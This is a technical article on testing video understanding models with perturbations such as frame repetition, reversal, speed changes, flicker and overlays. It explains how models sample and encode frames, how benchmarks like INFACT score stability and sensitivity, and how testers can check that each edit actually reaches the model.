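# Temporal and overlay perturbations as robustness tests for video understanding models

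## How video models receive a video and what these tests change

A video understanding model is a machine-learning system that takes a video and returns a label or an answer in words. One way to test such a model is to alter the video in a controlled way and compare the answers before and after. These alterations, called perturbations, include repeating frames, playing a segment backwards, changing the speed, making the colours flicker and placing a second picture over a corner of the video. Some perturbations leave the right answer unchanged, so a robust model should still return it. Others remove the evidence for the answer, and a model that still returns it was probably not using that evidence.

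Testers apply these changes to two kinds of model. An action classifier scores a short clip against a fixed list of actions, such as "opening a door" or "pouring water", and the highest-scoring action counts as its answer. It doesn't take questions. Researchers built the early benchmarks of corrupted video around classifiers. A video LLM is a language model that takes video frames as input and answers in text, so the tester can ask what colour the car is, or whether the cook added the salt before the oil. A classifier's fixed list limits what a test can show. If someone reverses a clip of a door opening, the classifier can give the new correct answer only if "closing a door" is on its list. With a video LLM, the tester can write a question that depends on the order of events.

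Both kinds of model usually receive a few dozen still frames, shrunk and cut into squares, rather than the whole video. A perturbation can affect a model only by changing this input.

### From file to answer

The software around the model first decodes the file, turning the compressed data back into full frames. It then picks the few frames that the model will receive, a step called frame sampling. One common rule spreads a fixed number of frames, called the frame budget, evenly over the clip. The other samples at a fixed rate, such as one frame per second, usually with a cap on the total.

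A 60-second clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames. With a budget of 16 frames, the stride (the time between neighbouring sampled frames) is 60/16 = 3.75 seconds, and the model never receives the other 1,784 frames. Sampling at one frame a second gives 60 frames and a stride of one second. If the clip is twice as long, the 16-frame budget gives a stride of 7.5 seconds, while sampling at one frame a second keeps the stride at one second and gives 120 frames. Under either rule, an edit shorter than the stride can fall between two sampled frames and leave the model's input unchanged.

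When a video is too long to sample at a fixed rate within the frame limit, the model receives a fixed number of evenly spaced frames instead. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) used the standard preprocessing for Qwen3-VL, an open video LLM, with a target of two frames a second and a limit of 128 frames per clip on one benchmark and 32 on another. If a clip would have exceeded the limit, the software spaced the permitted frames evenly, and the actual rate fell below the target. *NEST* (2026), a dataset for long-video understanding, requested one frame a second from Qwen3-VL, but the software limited each film to 768 frames, which is about 0.13 frames a second for the average film in the set, or one frame every seven or eight seconds.

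So the input a model receives depends on the test as well as the model. For Qwen3-VL, *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a dataset on video editing, allowed up to 2,048 frames, while *CapRiCorn-1K* (2026), a captioning benchmark, allowed 768 and called this the recommended setting for long videos. InternVL3.5, another open model, received 32 frames in *MEDit-Bench*, up to 48 in *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for recognising specialised actions, and up to 200 in *CapRiCorn-1K*. Some of these rules give the following results for the 60-second clip.

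| Model or pipeline | Evaluation | Sampling rule | Frames received | Stride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | *MEDit-Bench* | 2 a second, at most 2,048 | 120 | 0.5 s |
| Qwen3-VL preprocessing | *PhysBrain 1.5*, on MVBench | 2 a second, at most 32 | 32 | 1.9 s |
| InternVL3.5 | *MEDit-Bench* | 32, evenly spaced | 32 | 1.9 s |
| InternVL3.5 | *VideoNet* | evenly spaced, at most 48 | 48 | 1.25 s |
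| GPT-5 | *MEDit-Bench* | 1 a second, cut to 50 for clips of 50 to 80 seconds | 50 | 1.2 s |
| GPT-5.4 | *VideoNet* | 1 a second, at most 256 | 60 | 1 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *VideoNet* | 1 a second | 60 | 1 s |

For clips longer than 80 seconds, *MEDit-Bench* gave GPT-5 every four frames as a single image, arranged in a two-by-two grid. Reordering the frames of such a clip therefore partly changes where they appear within each image.

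According to Google's documentation for the Gemini API, all Gemini models sample video at one frame a second by default, though a tester can change the rate. Fast action may lose detail at the default rate. Four of the Flash models (3.5 Flash Lite, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8) also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which stretches of picture, sound or transcript to load while it runs. Google recommends this mode as a general starting point, but it is poorly suited to comparing a video before and after an edit, because the two runs may load different frames for reasons unrelated to the edit, and the tester can't set a frame rate or clipping interval. The response lists each load as a step, so the tester can check which mode ran.

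Next, the software resizes each frame. Qwen3-VL's preprocessing keeps the aspect ratio and rounds height and width to multiples of 32 pixels. The vision encoder, the part of the network that turns pictures into numbers, then divides the frame into patches 16 pixels square. A small network merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, the unit of input to a language model (Qwen team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A frame of 512 by 512 pixels has 1,024 patches and becomes 256 tokens.

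A video's length can affect the resolution of its frames. *MEDit-Bench* capped the total number of pixels across all of Qwen3-VL's frames, so longer videos got smaller frames. At a fixed sampling rate, a copy slowed to half speed supplies twice as many frames, so each frame may have a lower resolution than in the original. A tester could then wrongly attribute a resulting loss of accuracy to the speed.

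Many models also merge neighbouring frames. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, inspected 16 open models and found that eight of them, InternVL3.5 among these, encode each frame alone. The other eight, which include the Qwen-VL models and GLM-4.1V, encode frames two at a time, so that 120 sampled frames become 60 sets of tokens. The newer Qwen3.5 has the same arrangement, to judge by the defaults in Keras' *Qwen3_5VideoConverter*, a preprocessing component of the Keras software library. For two frames *a* and *b*, the first layer of such an encoder computes

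U(a, b) = ½ W₊ ∗ (a + b) + ½ W₋ ∗ (a − b)

Here ∗ stands for sliding a filter across the picture, W₊ is the sum of the filter weights for the first and second frame, and W₋ is the difference between them. Swapping the frames doesn't change the first term, so only the second term carries their order. Zhao and colleagues found that W₋ had between 0.5% and 9.3% of the magnitude of W₊ in all eight models, so the result is close to a double exposure of the two frames.

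They checked this by swapping the two frames of each pair and, in a separate run, replacing both with their average. On videos with a stride above two seconds, accuracy for Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V stayed within 0.6 points of the normal run. A reordering test that exchanges frames only within pairs would therefore barely affect these models at long strides, but the check did not cover short strides, where the two frames of a pair differ mostly by motion. If a stutter fills a pair with two copies of one frame, the second term is zero, and the Qwen-VL models process the pair just as they would a still image, which they encode by duplicating it.

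Sampled frames preserve less motion when the stride between them is longer. In 400 long videos, Zhao and colleagues measured a median similarity of 0.28 between frames one second apart, 0.15 at two seconds and 0.09 at three, which is about as dissimilar as frames from different videos. Frames in short clips stayed similar for longer (0.14 at eight seconds). A model given 16 frames from a minute of varied footage sees one about every four seconds, so its input is something close to a series of separate still images.

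A still frame does not record when it occurred, so the software supplies the time separately. Qwen2.5-VL tied its position codes (numbers that give each token a place in the sequence) to absolute time. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, this produced very large and sparse numbers on long videos, so Qwen3-VL instead writes the time as text, for example "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. Gemini adds a timestamp every second. *MEDit-Bench* put a written time label before each frame it sent to GPT-5. These labels normally follow the file's clock, so if a tester reverses the file itself, they still count upwards and do not reveal the edit. But if a tester shuffles the frames after sampling and each frame keeps its old label, the labels show the model the original order.

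The language model finally processes the visual tokens together with the question and generates its answer as text.

### Models that read the compressed stream

Some 2026 designs use the data a codec such as H.264 stores, rather than treating a video as a set of sampled pictures. *See Without Decoding* (2026) describes the basic scheme, in which the codec divides the video into groups of pictures that each open with an I-frame, a complete image. The P-frames after it store only changes: motion vectors, which record how far each block of pixels has moved, and residuals, which record the pixel differences left after that movement. Learning from this data predates video LLMs. *Keyframes First, Motion Second* (2026) names two systems, CoViAR and DMC-Net, that recognised actions directly from I-frames, motion vectors and residuals.

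*CoPE-VideoLM* (Sarkar, Pautrat and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a video LLM. The system first re-encodes each video at 30 frames a second in groups of 240, then combines the changes of 30 frames at a time to give one step per second. An ordinary vision encoder processes the I-frames. For the P-frames, a small network condenses the motion vectors into four tokens and the residuals into another four. In the lightest setting, the 60-second clip would become eight full images and 52 sets of eight tokens. This setting scored 64.7% on PerceptionTest, a video question-answering benchmark. LLaVA-Video-7B, the model it builds on, scored 60.4% with the same full images and no motion data. The two models had different training data, so the motion tokens may not account for the whole gain.

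*LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) uses the stream to allocate its tokens. It starts a new group of frames each time the bytes that the codec used for predicted frames add up to a set total, within a minimum and maximum group length, so groups are shorter where the video is busier. From each group, the system keeps one full image and the patches with the most motion and residual. The benefit is clearest for fast repeated movement. JumpScore, the paper's own benchmark, has 189 rope-skipping videos in which the model must list the start of every jump, and a jump takes about 0.4 seconds. Stream input beat frame sampling on JumpScore by 17.3 points at equal token budgets. The average gain on three other benchmarks for locating events in time was 9.7 points, a figure that the abstract wrongly attributes to JumpScore. The model also accepts ordinary sampled frames, so anyone testing it has to record which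 input each run used.

When a frame is held, a model that samples frames receives the same picture several times. In a compressed stream, however, a copy of the previous frame has no motion and almost no residual, so Sarkar and colleagues' model would receive a few tokens that encode the lack of change. In *LLaVA-OneVision-2*, a freeze could also change how the rest of the video is grouped, because the quota is the total byte count divided by a target number of groups. A freeze that replaces moving footage lowers the total and therefore the quota, so the untouched parts of the video reach the quota sooner and split into more groups.

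With evenly spaced sampling, a reversed clip delivers nearly the same stills in the opposite order. A stream-reading model receives new motion vectors and residuals, because the tester has to decode the frames, reverse their order and encode them again. *Video Codec-Guided Training-Free Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026) points out that residuals can mark content that has just come into view. When a man walks behind a wall, the codec has little new to store, but in the reversed clip he emerges and the codec has to store him as new picture content. All of this is deduced from the designs, and a tester should confirm it on the model at hand.

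*RESUME* (2026) discusses other systems of this type, including AdaCodec and ReMoRa. The method in *Video Codec-Guided Training-Free Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* also uses codec data, but it still samples frames and uses the data only to reduce the number of tokens they produce.

### The five families of perturbation

A high score on an ordinary video benchmark is little evidence that a model uses temporal information, because a single frame can be enough to answer the questions. *Keyframes First, Motion Second* notes that models given only one frame are competitive on many video-language benchmarks. *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency* (2025), which introduced the TemRobBench benchmark, found that when frames were out of order, the models it tested relied too much on prior knowledge of what usually happens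 in such a scene.

Temporal and overlay perturbations go after this weakness because they leave most single frames recognisable and alter when, or alongside what, those frames appear. Heavy blur can make a model fail simply because the detail has gone. A reversed clip still has its detail, so the tester has better grounds for tying a changed answer (or a suspiciously unchanged one) to time. The perturbations fall into five families:

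- Repeating, freezing and dropping frames makes motion halt or jump; a stutter, in which frames repeat or hold so that motion stops briefly, resembles the freezes that *VQAThinker* (2025) attributes to network buffering and encoder faults.
- Reversing and reordering keeps the frames and changes their sequence, over the whole clip or segment by segment.
- Changing the playback speed keeps the order and alters how long events take, either evenly, as in the double-speed version that *VideoSTF* (2026) includes among its stress tests, or through a speed ramp, a speed that changes in the course of the clip.
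- Flickering colour and brightness leaves objects and events in place but gives neighbouring frames a different look; in chromatic flicker, the colour of the whole frame shifts by an amount that varies from frame to frame.
- Adding an overlay puts unrelated content on screen at the same time as the original, most often as an inset, a smaller picture or video inside the main one.

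## Fixing the right answer before altering the video

An edit can test a model only if the tester knows what the correct answer is after the edit. The same edit can be used in three kinds of test. A stability test checks that the model keeps its answer when the edit leaves that answer correct, while a sensitivity test checks that the model abandons its answer when the edit makes it wrong. In a detection test, the question is about the edit itself, such as whether the clip is running backwards.

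The question, as much as the edit, determines which of these tests a tester is running. For example, a clip might show one person opening a red door over four seconds.

| Question | Edit | Right answer before | Right answer after | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the door? | Reversal | Red | Red | Stability |
| Is the door being opened or closed? | Reversal | Opened | Closed | Sensitivity |
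| Is the door being opened or closed? | Frame shuffling | Opened | Neither has support | Sensitivity |
| How many seconds of the clip does the movement take? | Half speed | 4 | 8 | Sensitivity |
| How many people are visible? | Inset showing two people | 1 | 3 | Sensitivity |
| How many people are visible in the main picture? | Inset showing two people | 1 | 1 | Stability |
| Is the clip playing forwards or backwards? | Reversal | Forwards | Backwards, if anything shows it | Detection |

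Small changes in wording move a question from one row to another. Without "of the clip", the question about seconds is ambiguous, because a viewer who notices the slow motion could fairly say the real door took four seconds.

A label-preserving perturbation is an edit that leaves the original answer right, while a label-changing perturbation makes that answer wrong or unsupported. Mistaking one for the other reverses the interpretation of the result. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) took 200 videos from MVBench, a general question-answering benchmark, and dropped or shuffled frames with a probability of 0.2. It counted a stable score as robustness. ShareGPT4Video-8B, an open video LLM, did well, as its score rose by 3.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet lost more and were rated less robust, although the paper acknowledges that they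 may have relied more on precise timing.

In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) also shuffled frames, but only for order-sensitive questions (those that can't be answered without knowing the order of events), and they counted an unchanged answer as a failure. ShareGPT4Video-8B is one of the weaker models on their benchmark because it rarely changed its answer. A model should keep its answer after shuffling if the question is about the colour of a door, but not if it is about which way the door moved. If a set mixes the two kinds of question, the average can't show whether a low response to shuffling is good or bad.

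### Edits that supply a new answer

When a clip is reversed, the tester can often derive the new right answer from the original label, without labelling the clip again. Price and Damen (2019), in *Retro-Actions*, worked out how often this is possible in two datasets of short labelled clips by considering what each action means and then watching reversed examples. Some actions keep their label when reversed. Others swap labels with a partner, as "open" and "close" do. The rest have no matching label in the dataset once reversed, and many of them look unnatural.

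| Dataset | Actions | Label stays | Label swaps with a partner | Realistic, but no label exists | Unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester (hand gestures) | 27 | 8 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Something-Something (handling objects) | 174 | 34 | 32 | 28 | 80 |

On Something-Something, reversing a video gives a usable new label for only 32 of the 174 actions. If the dataset has no label for the reversed action, a tester using a video LLM can add the missing label, such as "taking something from underneath something", as an answer option.

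The 80 unrealistic actions are better for testing whether a model can detect reversal. In a reversed throw, the object leaps up from the floor, but a reversed door-opening looks like an ordinary door-closing, so there is nothing to detect. Price and Damen checked their judgement of which actions look realistic in reverse with 257 online workers, who saw an original clip beside a reversed clip from the partner action and picked the better example. For 86 of 88 actions, the workers' choices stayed within three standard deviations of an even split. Failing to tell which way such a clip is running should therefore not count as a model error. Tests that ask a model to spot other tampering, such as a frozen stretch, also need the edit to leave a visible trace.

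When a video is cut into its events and rearranged, the new sequence is the correct answer. TemRobBench likewise relabels questions to fit the altered video. Shuffling single frames removes support for the old answer without providing a new one. For example, once the frames of a swinging door are in random order, neither "opened" nor "closed" is right. Adding an option such as "the order cannot be determined" would provide a correct answer, but it would also make the item partly a test of whether the model detects the shuffling.

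### Why the new answer is the stricter test

If the edit makes the old answer wrong without establishing a new correct one, the model passes by giving any other answer. With four options, a model that picks at random after the edit passes three times in four, compared with once in four if only the new answer counts.

In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three models videos of three to six events each and asked them to put descriptions of the events in the right order. The 830 videos came from MECD and HiREST, two datasets with step-by-step captions. The researchers first used GPT-4o to remove words from the descriptions, like "then" or "that man", that could reveal the order without the video. After the first test, they rearranged the events in the videos and asked again, counting only the new order as correct.

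| Model | MECD, original order | MECD, rearranged | HiREST, original order | HiREST, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 2.1% | 35.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.6% | 1.8% | 26.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.6% | 2.6% | 25.3% | 2.7% |

To find out why the models failed, Ahn and colleagues looked at the videos that a model had ordered correctly before the rearrangement but incorrectly after it. They call the share of these videos for which the model gave the same order both times the biased ratio. It was between 78% and 93% for every model and dataset, so in most failures the model had repeated its original answer. For example, GPT-4o put the steps of a campfire video in the usual order (arrange the stones, light the pine needles, look at the ashes) and repeated that order when the ashes came first.

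Most of the answers GPT-4o changed on MECD were also wrong for the rearranged video, which a test that checked only for the old answers would have missed. The model's biased ratio was 80%. If every rearrangement changed the order, it abandoned between 20% and 24% of its originally correct answers, a modest apparent sensitivity to time, and at most 5% of those answers can have changed to the correct new order.

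*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) shows that scoring against the old answer alone can also make a model look worse than it is. Rahman used three tasks from TVBench, a benchmark of temporal questions, whose answers change predictably when the video is reversed: which way something moves, which scene changes into which, and which of two actions comes first. He left out any item whose new answer was missing from the options. In one condition, he reversed the pictures but kept the model's internal position codes in their forward order. Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement with the old answers on the movement task fell from 38% to 5%, which alone could mean that the conflict had confused the model. But it scored 65% against the new answers, where guessing would give 25%, so it had followed the reversed pictures.

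A model's failure to give the new answer after a video is reversed is weaker evidence than it looks, because reversed footage is itself harder. Rahman tested seven models on 95 reversed clips that come with TempCompass, another temporal benchmark. Accuracy was 19 to 33 points lower than on the originals, although only the playback direction had changed. The fair baseline for a reversal test is therefore the model's accuracy on ordinary reversed clips, not on forward ones.

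### INFACT: stability and sensitivity in one benchmark

In March 2026, Yang and colleagues published INFACT, the fullest attempt to run both kinds of test side by side. It has 9,800 questions, each with its own video. Faithfulness questions, such as what colour a T-shirt is or what a person did after sitting down, can be answered from the video alone. Factuality questions also require outside knowledge, for instance to identify the city in a video, judge whether the steps of a repair come in a workable order, or tell whether a generated clip breaks the laws of physics.

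Each question runs in up to four modes:

- Base: the video as it is.
- Visual Degradation: random noise, motion blur, or compression to about 15% of the original bitrate.
- Evidence Corruption: irrelevant or misleading captions laid over the picture, garbled and mistimed subtitles, or adversarial noise (small pixel changes computed to mislead vision encoders).
- Temporal Intervention: shuffled or reversed frames, for order-sensitive questions only.

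Degradation and corruption should preserve the answer, and Yang and colleagues score them by the resist rate. Temporal intervention should invalidate it, and for this they use the temporal sensitivity score. Write f(V, q) for the model's answer to question q about video V, y for the original right answer, p for the edit, and # for "the number of items where". Then

Resist rate = #[f(V, q) = y and f(p(V), q) = y] / #[f(V, q) = y]

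Temporal sensitivity score = #[f(V, q) = y and f(p(V), q) ≠ y] / #[f(V, q) = y], over order-sensitive questions only

The temporal sensitivity score and the resist rate both leave out questions that the model got wrong on the original video. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 order-sensitive questions correctly, and 84 of those answers stay the same when the video is reversed. Its temporal sensitivity score is 36/120, or 30%, and its resist rate on the same items is 84/120, or 70%. The two measures always add up to 100% on the same items and edit, so the tester can decide which one to report only by knowing the right answer after the edit.

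#### Did the edits do what they should?

To check that the preserving edits left the answer unchanged, three people judged 200 altered items for each edit without seeing the official answers. They first decided whether the question still had an answer and then chose one. Between 98.5% and 100% of the items remained answerable, and among those the majority choice matched the official answer at least 99.5% of the time. In a separate check of captions, irrelevant ones did no harm, but with misleading ones only 94.0% of items stayed answerable, and 94.5% of those kept their answer. A perfect model would therefore have a resist rate somewhat below 100% on misleading captions.

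The audit covered only the answer-preserving edits. Yang and colleagues assumed that shuffling and reversal invalidate the old answer, but this is doubtful for some of the benchmark's question types. For questions about whether an action occurs at the beginning, middle or end of the video, reversal swaps "beginning" and "end" but leaves "middle" correct. Reversal also doesn't change the answer to a question about how many times a hammer's handle hits the floor. A similar human audit of the order-sensitive set would show how many of its items, if any, keep their old answer after these edits.

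Seven open models were tested on both order-sensitive questions and other questions. The other questions provide a useful control condition (a run that differs from the test only in lacking the feature under study). If reordering merely confused the models, they should have changed their answers to both kinds of question equally often.

| Model | Answers abandoned, order-sensitive questions | Answers abandoned, other questions | Difference |
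|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.0% | 9.0% | 19.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.0% | 8.0% | 17.0 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 22.5% | 5.5% | 17.0 points |
| Tarsier-34B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.5% | 4.5% | 16.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 19.5% | 6.0% | 13.5 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.0% | 6.0% | 8.0 points |

The difference ranges from 8 to 19 points, so the selection of order-sensitive questions did find a real difference between questions. The figures for other questions also show how much of a sensitivity score may be unrelated to order. Tarsier-34B's 21.5% is higher than any of its scores in the main results, so this comparison probably uses a different sample of questions.

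#### What the models scored

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models, 12 of them open, with 16 evenly spaced frames per video. Each cell in the table below gives faithfulness first, then factuality.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered videos | Resist rate, degradation | Resist rate, corruption | Temporal sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.4% / 75.2% | 89.8% / 90.8% | 92.1% / 90.8% | 53.7% / 71.9% |
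| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% / 67.8% | 86.5% / 90.9% | 87.9% / 89.3% | 31.8% / 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.2% / 52.1% | 81.8% / 84.2% | 83.4% / 80.4% | 26.9% / 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% / 54.1% | 78.6% / 79.7% | 77.7% / 74.7% | 20.7% / 33.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.6% / 49.8% | 82.8% / 87.1% | 83.2% / 78.3% | 20.6% / 0.0% |
| Tarsier-34B | 56.8% / 44.1% | 73.9% / 83.6% | 79.6% / 83.1% | 18.3% / 0.0% |
| PLLaVA-13B | 45.8% / 41.0% | 76.3% / 81.0% | 79.4% / 76.4% | 1.2% / 0.0% |

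All 14 models kept more than 70% of their correct answers under degradation and under corruption, so stability separates them less than sensitivity does. GPT-5.1 changed under a third of its faithfulness answers when the video lost the order that should have supported them, and even Gemini 3 Flash kept nearly half. On factuality, eight of the twelve open models scored zero under both shuffling and reversal. In a side test on 500 videos, increasing the number of frames from 8 to 32 did not consistently raise sensitivity.

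The paper also averages the two resist rates with the sensitivity score, and reports that this average correlates closely with accuracy on unaltered videos (0.978). The average is a poor guide, because a program that ignored the video and always gave the same answer to the same question would score 66.7%, from two resist rates of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. The best open model reached 64.0% on faithfulness and 63.0% on factuality, so the program would have beaten all twelve open models.

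### Two ways to misread the sensitivity score

The temporal sensitivity score rises with any change of answer, so a model can raise its score by guessing. If a model guesses at random among four options when the frames are shuffled, it changes about 75% of its correct answers and appears far more sensitive to time than Gemini 3 Flash did on faithfulness. A model that detects the shuffling can therefore get the same score as one that is only guessing.

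Comparing with other questions catches some of these failures, since a model that can no longer process the edited video will also change its answers about colours and objects. When the edit has a known new answer, scoring the model against that answer catches more. Guessing gives only 50% on questions with two possible answers, so guessing alone can't explain Gemini 3 Flash's 71.9% on factuality. GPT-5.1's 40.2% is less informative.

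Those factuality questions have their own problem, which is that a model that always gives the same answer gets a temporal sensitivity score of exactly zero. The order-sensitive questions come from the procedural category, where the model watches, for example, someone replacing a laptop screen and has to say whether the sequence of steps is correct or incorrect. A model that always says "correct" is right about every video whose steps are in order, but it scores zero because it gives the same answer after the shuffle. A model that always says "incorrect" also scores zero.

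This is probably what happened with the eight open models. Tarsier-34B changed 7.5% of its answers even on questions where order doesn't matter, and the two InternVL models changed about 6%. Models that tried to follow the steps and failed should have changed a few verdicts by accident, but none of the eight changed any. Order therefore had no effect on their verdicts, but the zeros don't show whether the models were unable to follow the steps or just leaned towards one answer given this wording. A tester can easily find out by counting how often the model gives each verdict on the unaltered videos.

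The temporal sensitivity score can also penalize a model for a correct answer. Yang and colleagues made the "incorrect" videos by shuffling the steps of instructional footage. If the frames of such a video are shuffled again, the sequence is still incorrect, so a model that gives the same answer is right, but the score counts this as a failure. A perfect model would score 50% if half of its originally correct answers were on such videos. Applying the edit only to videos whose steps were originally in the right order would fix this. The right answer after the edit would then always be "incorrect", which makes the test the stricter kind.

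### Finding questions that need the order

The value of a sensitivity test depends on its questions, and many questions that seem to be about time can be answered without temporal information. Ahn and colleagues shuffled the input frames of the 7B and 72B versions of LLaVA-OneVision, an open video LLM. They report that both versions kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks, though their table lists eight. The figures in the table range from 82.7% on TVBench to 104.4% on LongVideoBench, where the 7B model did slightly better with shuffled frames. On MVBench, the source of the 200 videos in the robustness test described earlier, the 7B model kept 98.6% of its accuracy.

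Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, found the same with newer models and on a much larger scale. They audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks and ran temporal probes on 51 of them with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. Given 32 shuffled frames, the models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy. Given a continuous tenth of the video, they kept 78%. Fifteen of the audited benchmarks are described in their papers as tests of temporal reasoning, and on six of these the models kept over 90% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled.

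Retention percentages like these make order seem less important than it is, because accuracy from guessing remains after any edit. On TVBench, LLaVA-OneVision-7B kept 83.7% of its accuracy after shuffling, falling from 45.3% to 37.9%. Rahman puts accuracy from guessing at about 31.5%, so the model's margin above chance fell from roughly 14 points to about 6, a loss of more than half. TVBench is a fairly good test of order. On other benchmarks, retention is so close to 100% that correcting for guessing would not make them good tests of order.

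A question's topic doesn't reliably indicate whether answering it requires the frame order. Rahman compared how much accuracy two model families, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, lost on TempCompass when he shuffled the frames and when he gave them only one frame.

| Question type | Loss with a single frame (Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL) | Loss with shuffled frames (Molmo2 / Qwen3-VL) |
|---|---|---|
| Change of an attribute | 46 / 52 points | 37 / 37 points |
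| Order of events | 29 / 21 points | 33 / 30 points |
| Direction | 17 / 19 points | 14 / 12 points |
| Speed | 11 / 11 points | 5 / 1 points |
| Action | 9 / 5 points | 1 / 1 points |

Surprisingly, the models needed several frames to judge speed but could do so with the frames in almost any order, so speed questions would be poorly suited to a shuffling test. On questions about the order of events, showing the models a single frame hurt performance less than shuffling did, because the single frame was always the first one, which reveals what happened first.

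#### Screening with a reference model

The usual remedy is to screen each question by running it through a strong model with less and less information. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) first sets aside questions that a model can answer from the text alone or without seeing the frames in order. It then calls a question temporal if GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro answers it correctly from ordered frames and wrongly from shuffled ones. The text check alone is not enough. INFACT filtered out questions that a model could answer without the video, and text-only accuracy was 26% to 31%, but this doesn't show whether a model could answer the remaining questions from a single frame.

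A single run per condition gives noisy labels. With four options, a model guessing without the frame order is still right a quarter of the time, and the screening then discards a good question. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) runs GPT-4o five times in each of four conditions (no frames, one frame, shuffled frames, ordered frames), reorders the answer options between runs, and counts a condition as correct only if all five answers are right. The chance of guessing all five correctly is about one in a thousand.

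The strict rule creates the opposite error, though. If a question doesn't depend on frame order and GPT-4o answers it correctly 90% of the time with either ordered or shuffled frames, the model has a 59% chance of getting five out of five in each condition. Assuming the runs are independent and the model fails when given only one frame, there is a 24% chance that it passes with ordered frames but not with shuffled ones, and the question is wrongly labeled "temporal". Comparing the number of right answers in the two conditions would be safer than comparing pass/fail results.

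Screens also differ on questions that the reference model can't answer at all. *DementiaCare-Bench* discards them, so at least one model has answered each remaining question. *TOC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about keeping track of objects, keeps them because they show no sign of being solvable without the order. Discarding them is better for a perturbation test, because a question that no model gets right on the original video never enters the sensitivity score, and some unanswerable questions are faulty. However, *TOC-Bench* is more careful about single frames. It tries several from different parts of the video, so that the result doesn't depend on one uninformative frame.

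*TempCore* (2025) sorts questions by whether accuracy depends on which frames the model receives. This is useful for choosing how many frames to use, but it doesn't test whether their order matters. For example, a model asked for the number on a bus that passes for two seconds needs frames that show the number, but it can receive them in any order.

The screening model should not be the model under test, whichever screening method a tester uses. Suppose a tester keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly when the video is in order and incorrectly when it is shuffled. That model's temporal sensitivity score on those questions is then 100% by construction, provided that its answers and the shuffle are the same the second time.

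#### Building the need for order into the questions

Pairs of clips offer a way around the reference model. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, define what a pair has to achieve. Take the frames of a clip as an unordered pile. A question is order-invariant if its answer depends only on the pile, as the colour of the door does. A set of labelled clips is order-necessary for two answers if the piles have the same distribution under both:

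P(pile | question, answer = c) = P(pile | question, answer = c′)

When this condition holds, the unordered frames give no evidence for c over c′, so a model that ignores order can do no better than always choosing the more common of the two. If c and c′ are equally common, its expected accuracy is 50%.

The condition applies to the whole set because a model can sometimes answer an order-sensitive question without using the order of the frames. Luan and colleagues give the example of clips in which objects speed up or slow down. Reversing any one clip changes its right answer, so each question passes a naive check. But if the clips with objects that speed up also tend to be shorter, or end with the object in a different place, a model can learn to infer the answer from the unordered frames.

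Reversal removes such cues. If a test includes every clip both forwards and backwards, with opposite right answers, the clips for each answer contain the same frames. Luan and colleagues built some of their synthetic training clips this way, but in others, such as those at constant speed, the frames match only approximately. To check whether the frames revealed the answer without their order, they trained a copy of Qwen3.5-9B on the same clips with the frames shuffled. It scored 52.0% on held-out clips, compared with 48.8% for the untrained model and 81.3% for a copy trained on ordered frames, so the unordered frames revealed very little.

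If such pairs count only when both answers are right, a model that always gives the same verdict scores zero, and one that flips a coin for each answer scores 25%. With real footage, the tester still has to look at the clips, because the reversed clip may show something that never happens.

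## Applying the change and checking that it reaches the model

Even when the correct answers have been established, a perturbation test can fail because the edit doesn't reach the model as intended. The sampling step may skip the edit, the encoder may blur it, or a leftover time label may reveal it. The score doesn't show these problems, so the tester has to control each step and check what reaches the model.

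### Editing the file or the sampled frames

A tester can edit the video file before the usual software decodes and samples it. This tests the whole system, including the chance that sampling skips the edit, so it suits someone who wants to know how a product will handle a stuttering camera feed. Alternatively, the tester can edit the frames after the software has sampled them from the clean video. This tests the model alone, because every edit is certain to be in the input.

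Results can differ a lot depending on whether the change is made before or after frames are sampled. *Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?* (Qu, Tang et al., 2025) criticises "needle in a haystack" tests, which check whether a model can find a piece of visual information hidden in a long video. These tests insert the information after sampling, so they can't show whether sampling would have missed it.

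The choice also affects comparisons between models. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues, 2025) compared small models with very different default rules. Qwen2.5-VL-3B takes two frames a second, up to 768 frames, while InternVL3-2B used 16 frames for its published MVBench result and Ovis2-2B used at most 12. The published scores were 67.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, 70.0% for InternVL3 and 64.9% for Ovis2. When all three models received two frames a second, with a minimum of 4 frames and a maximum of 96, they scored 64.3%, 65.1% and 65.8%, in the same order. The standard error is 0.76 points, so the new ranking is close to a tie, but InternVL3 no longer has its five-point lead over Ovis2.

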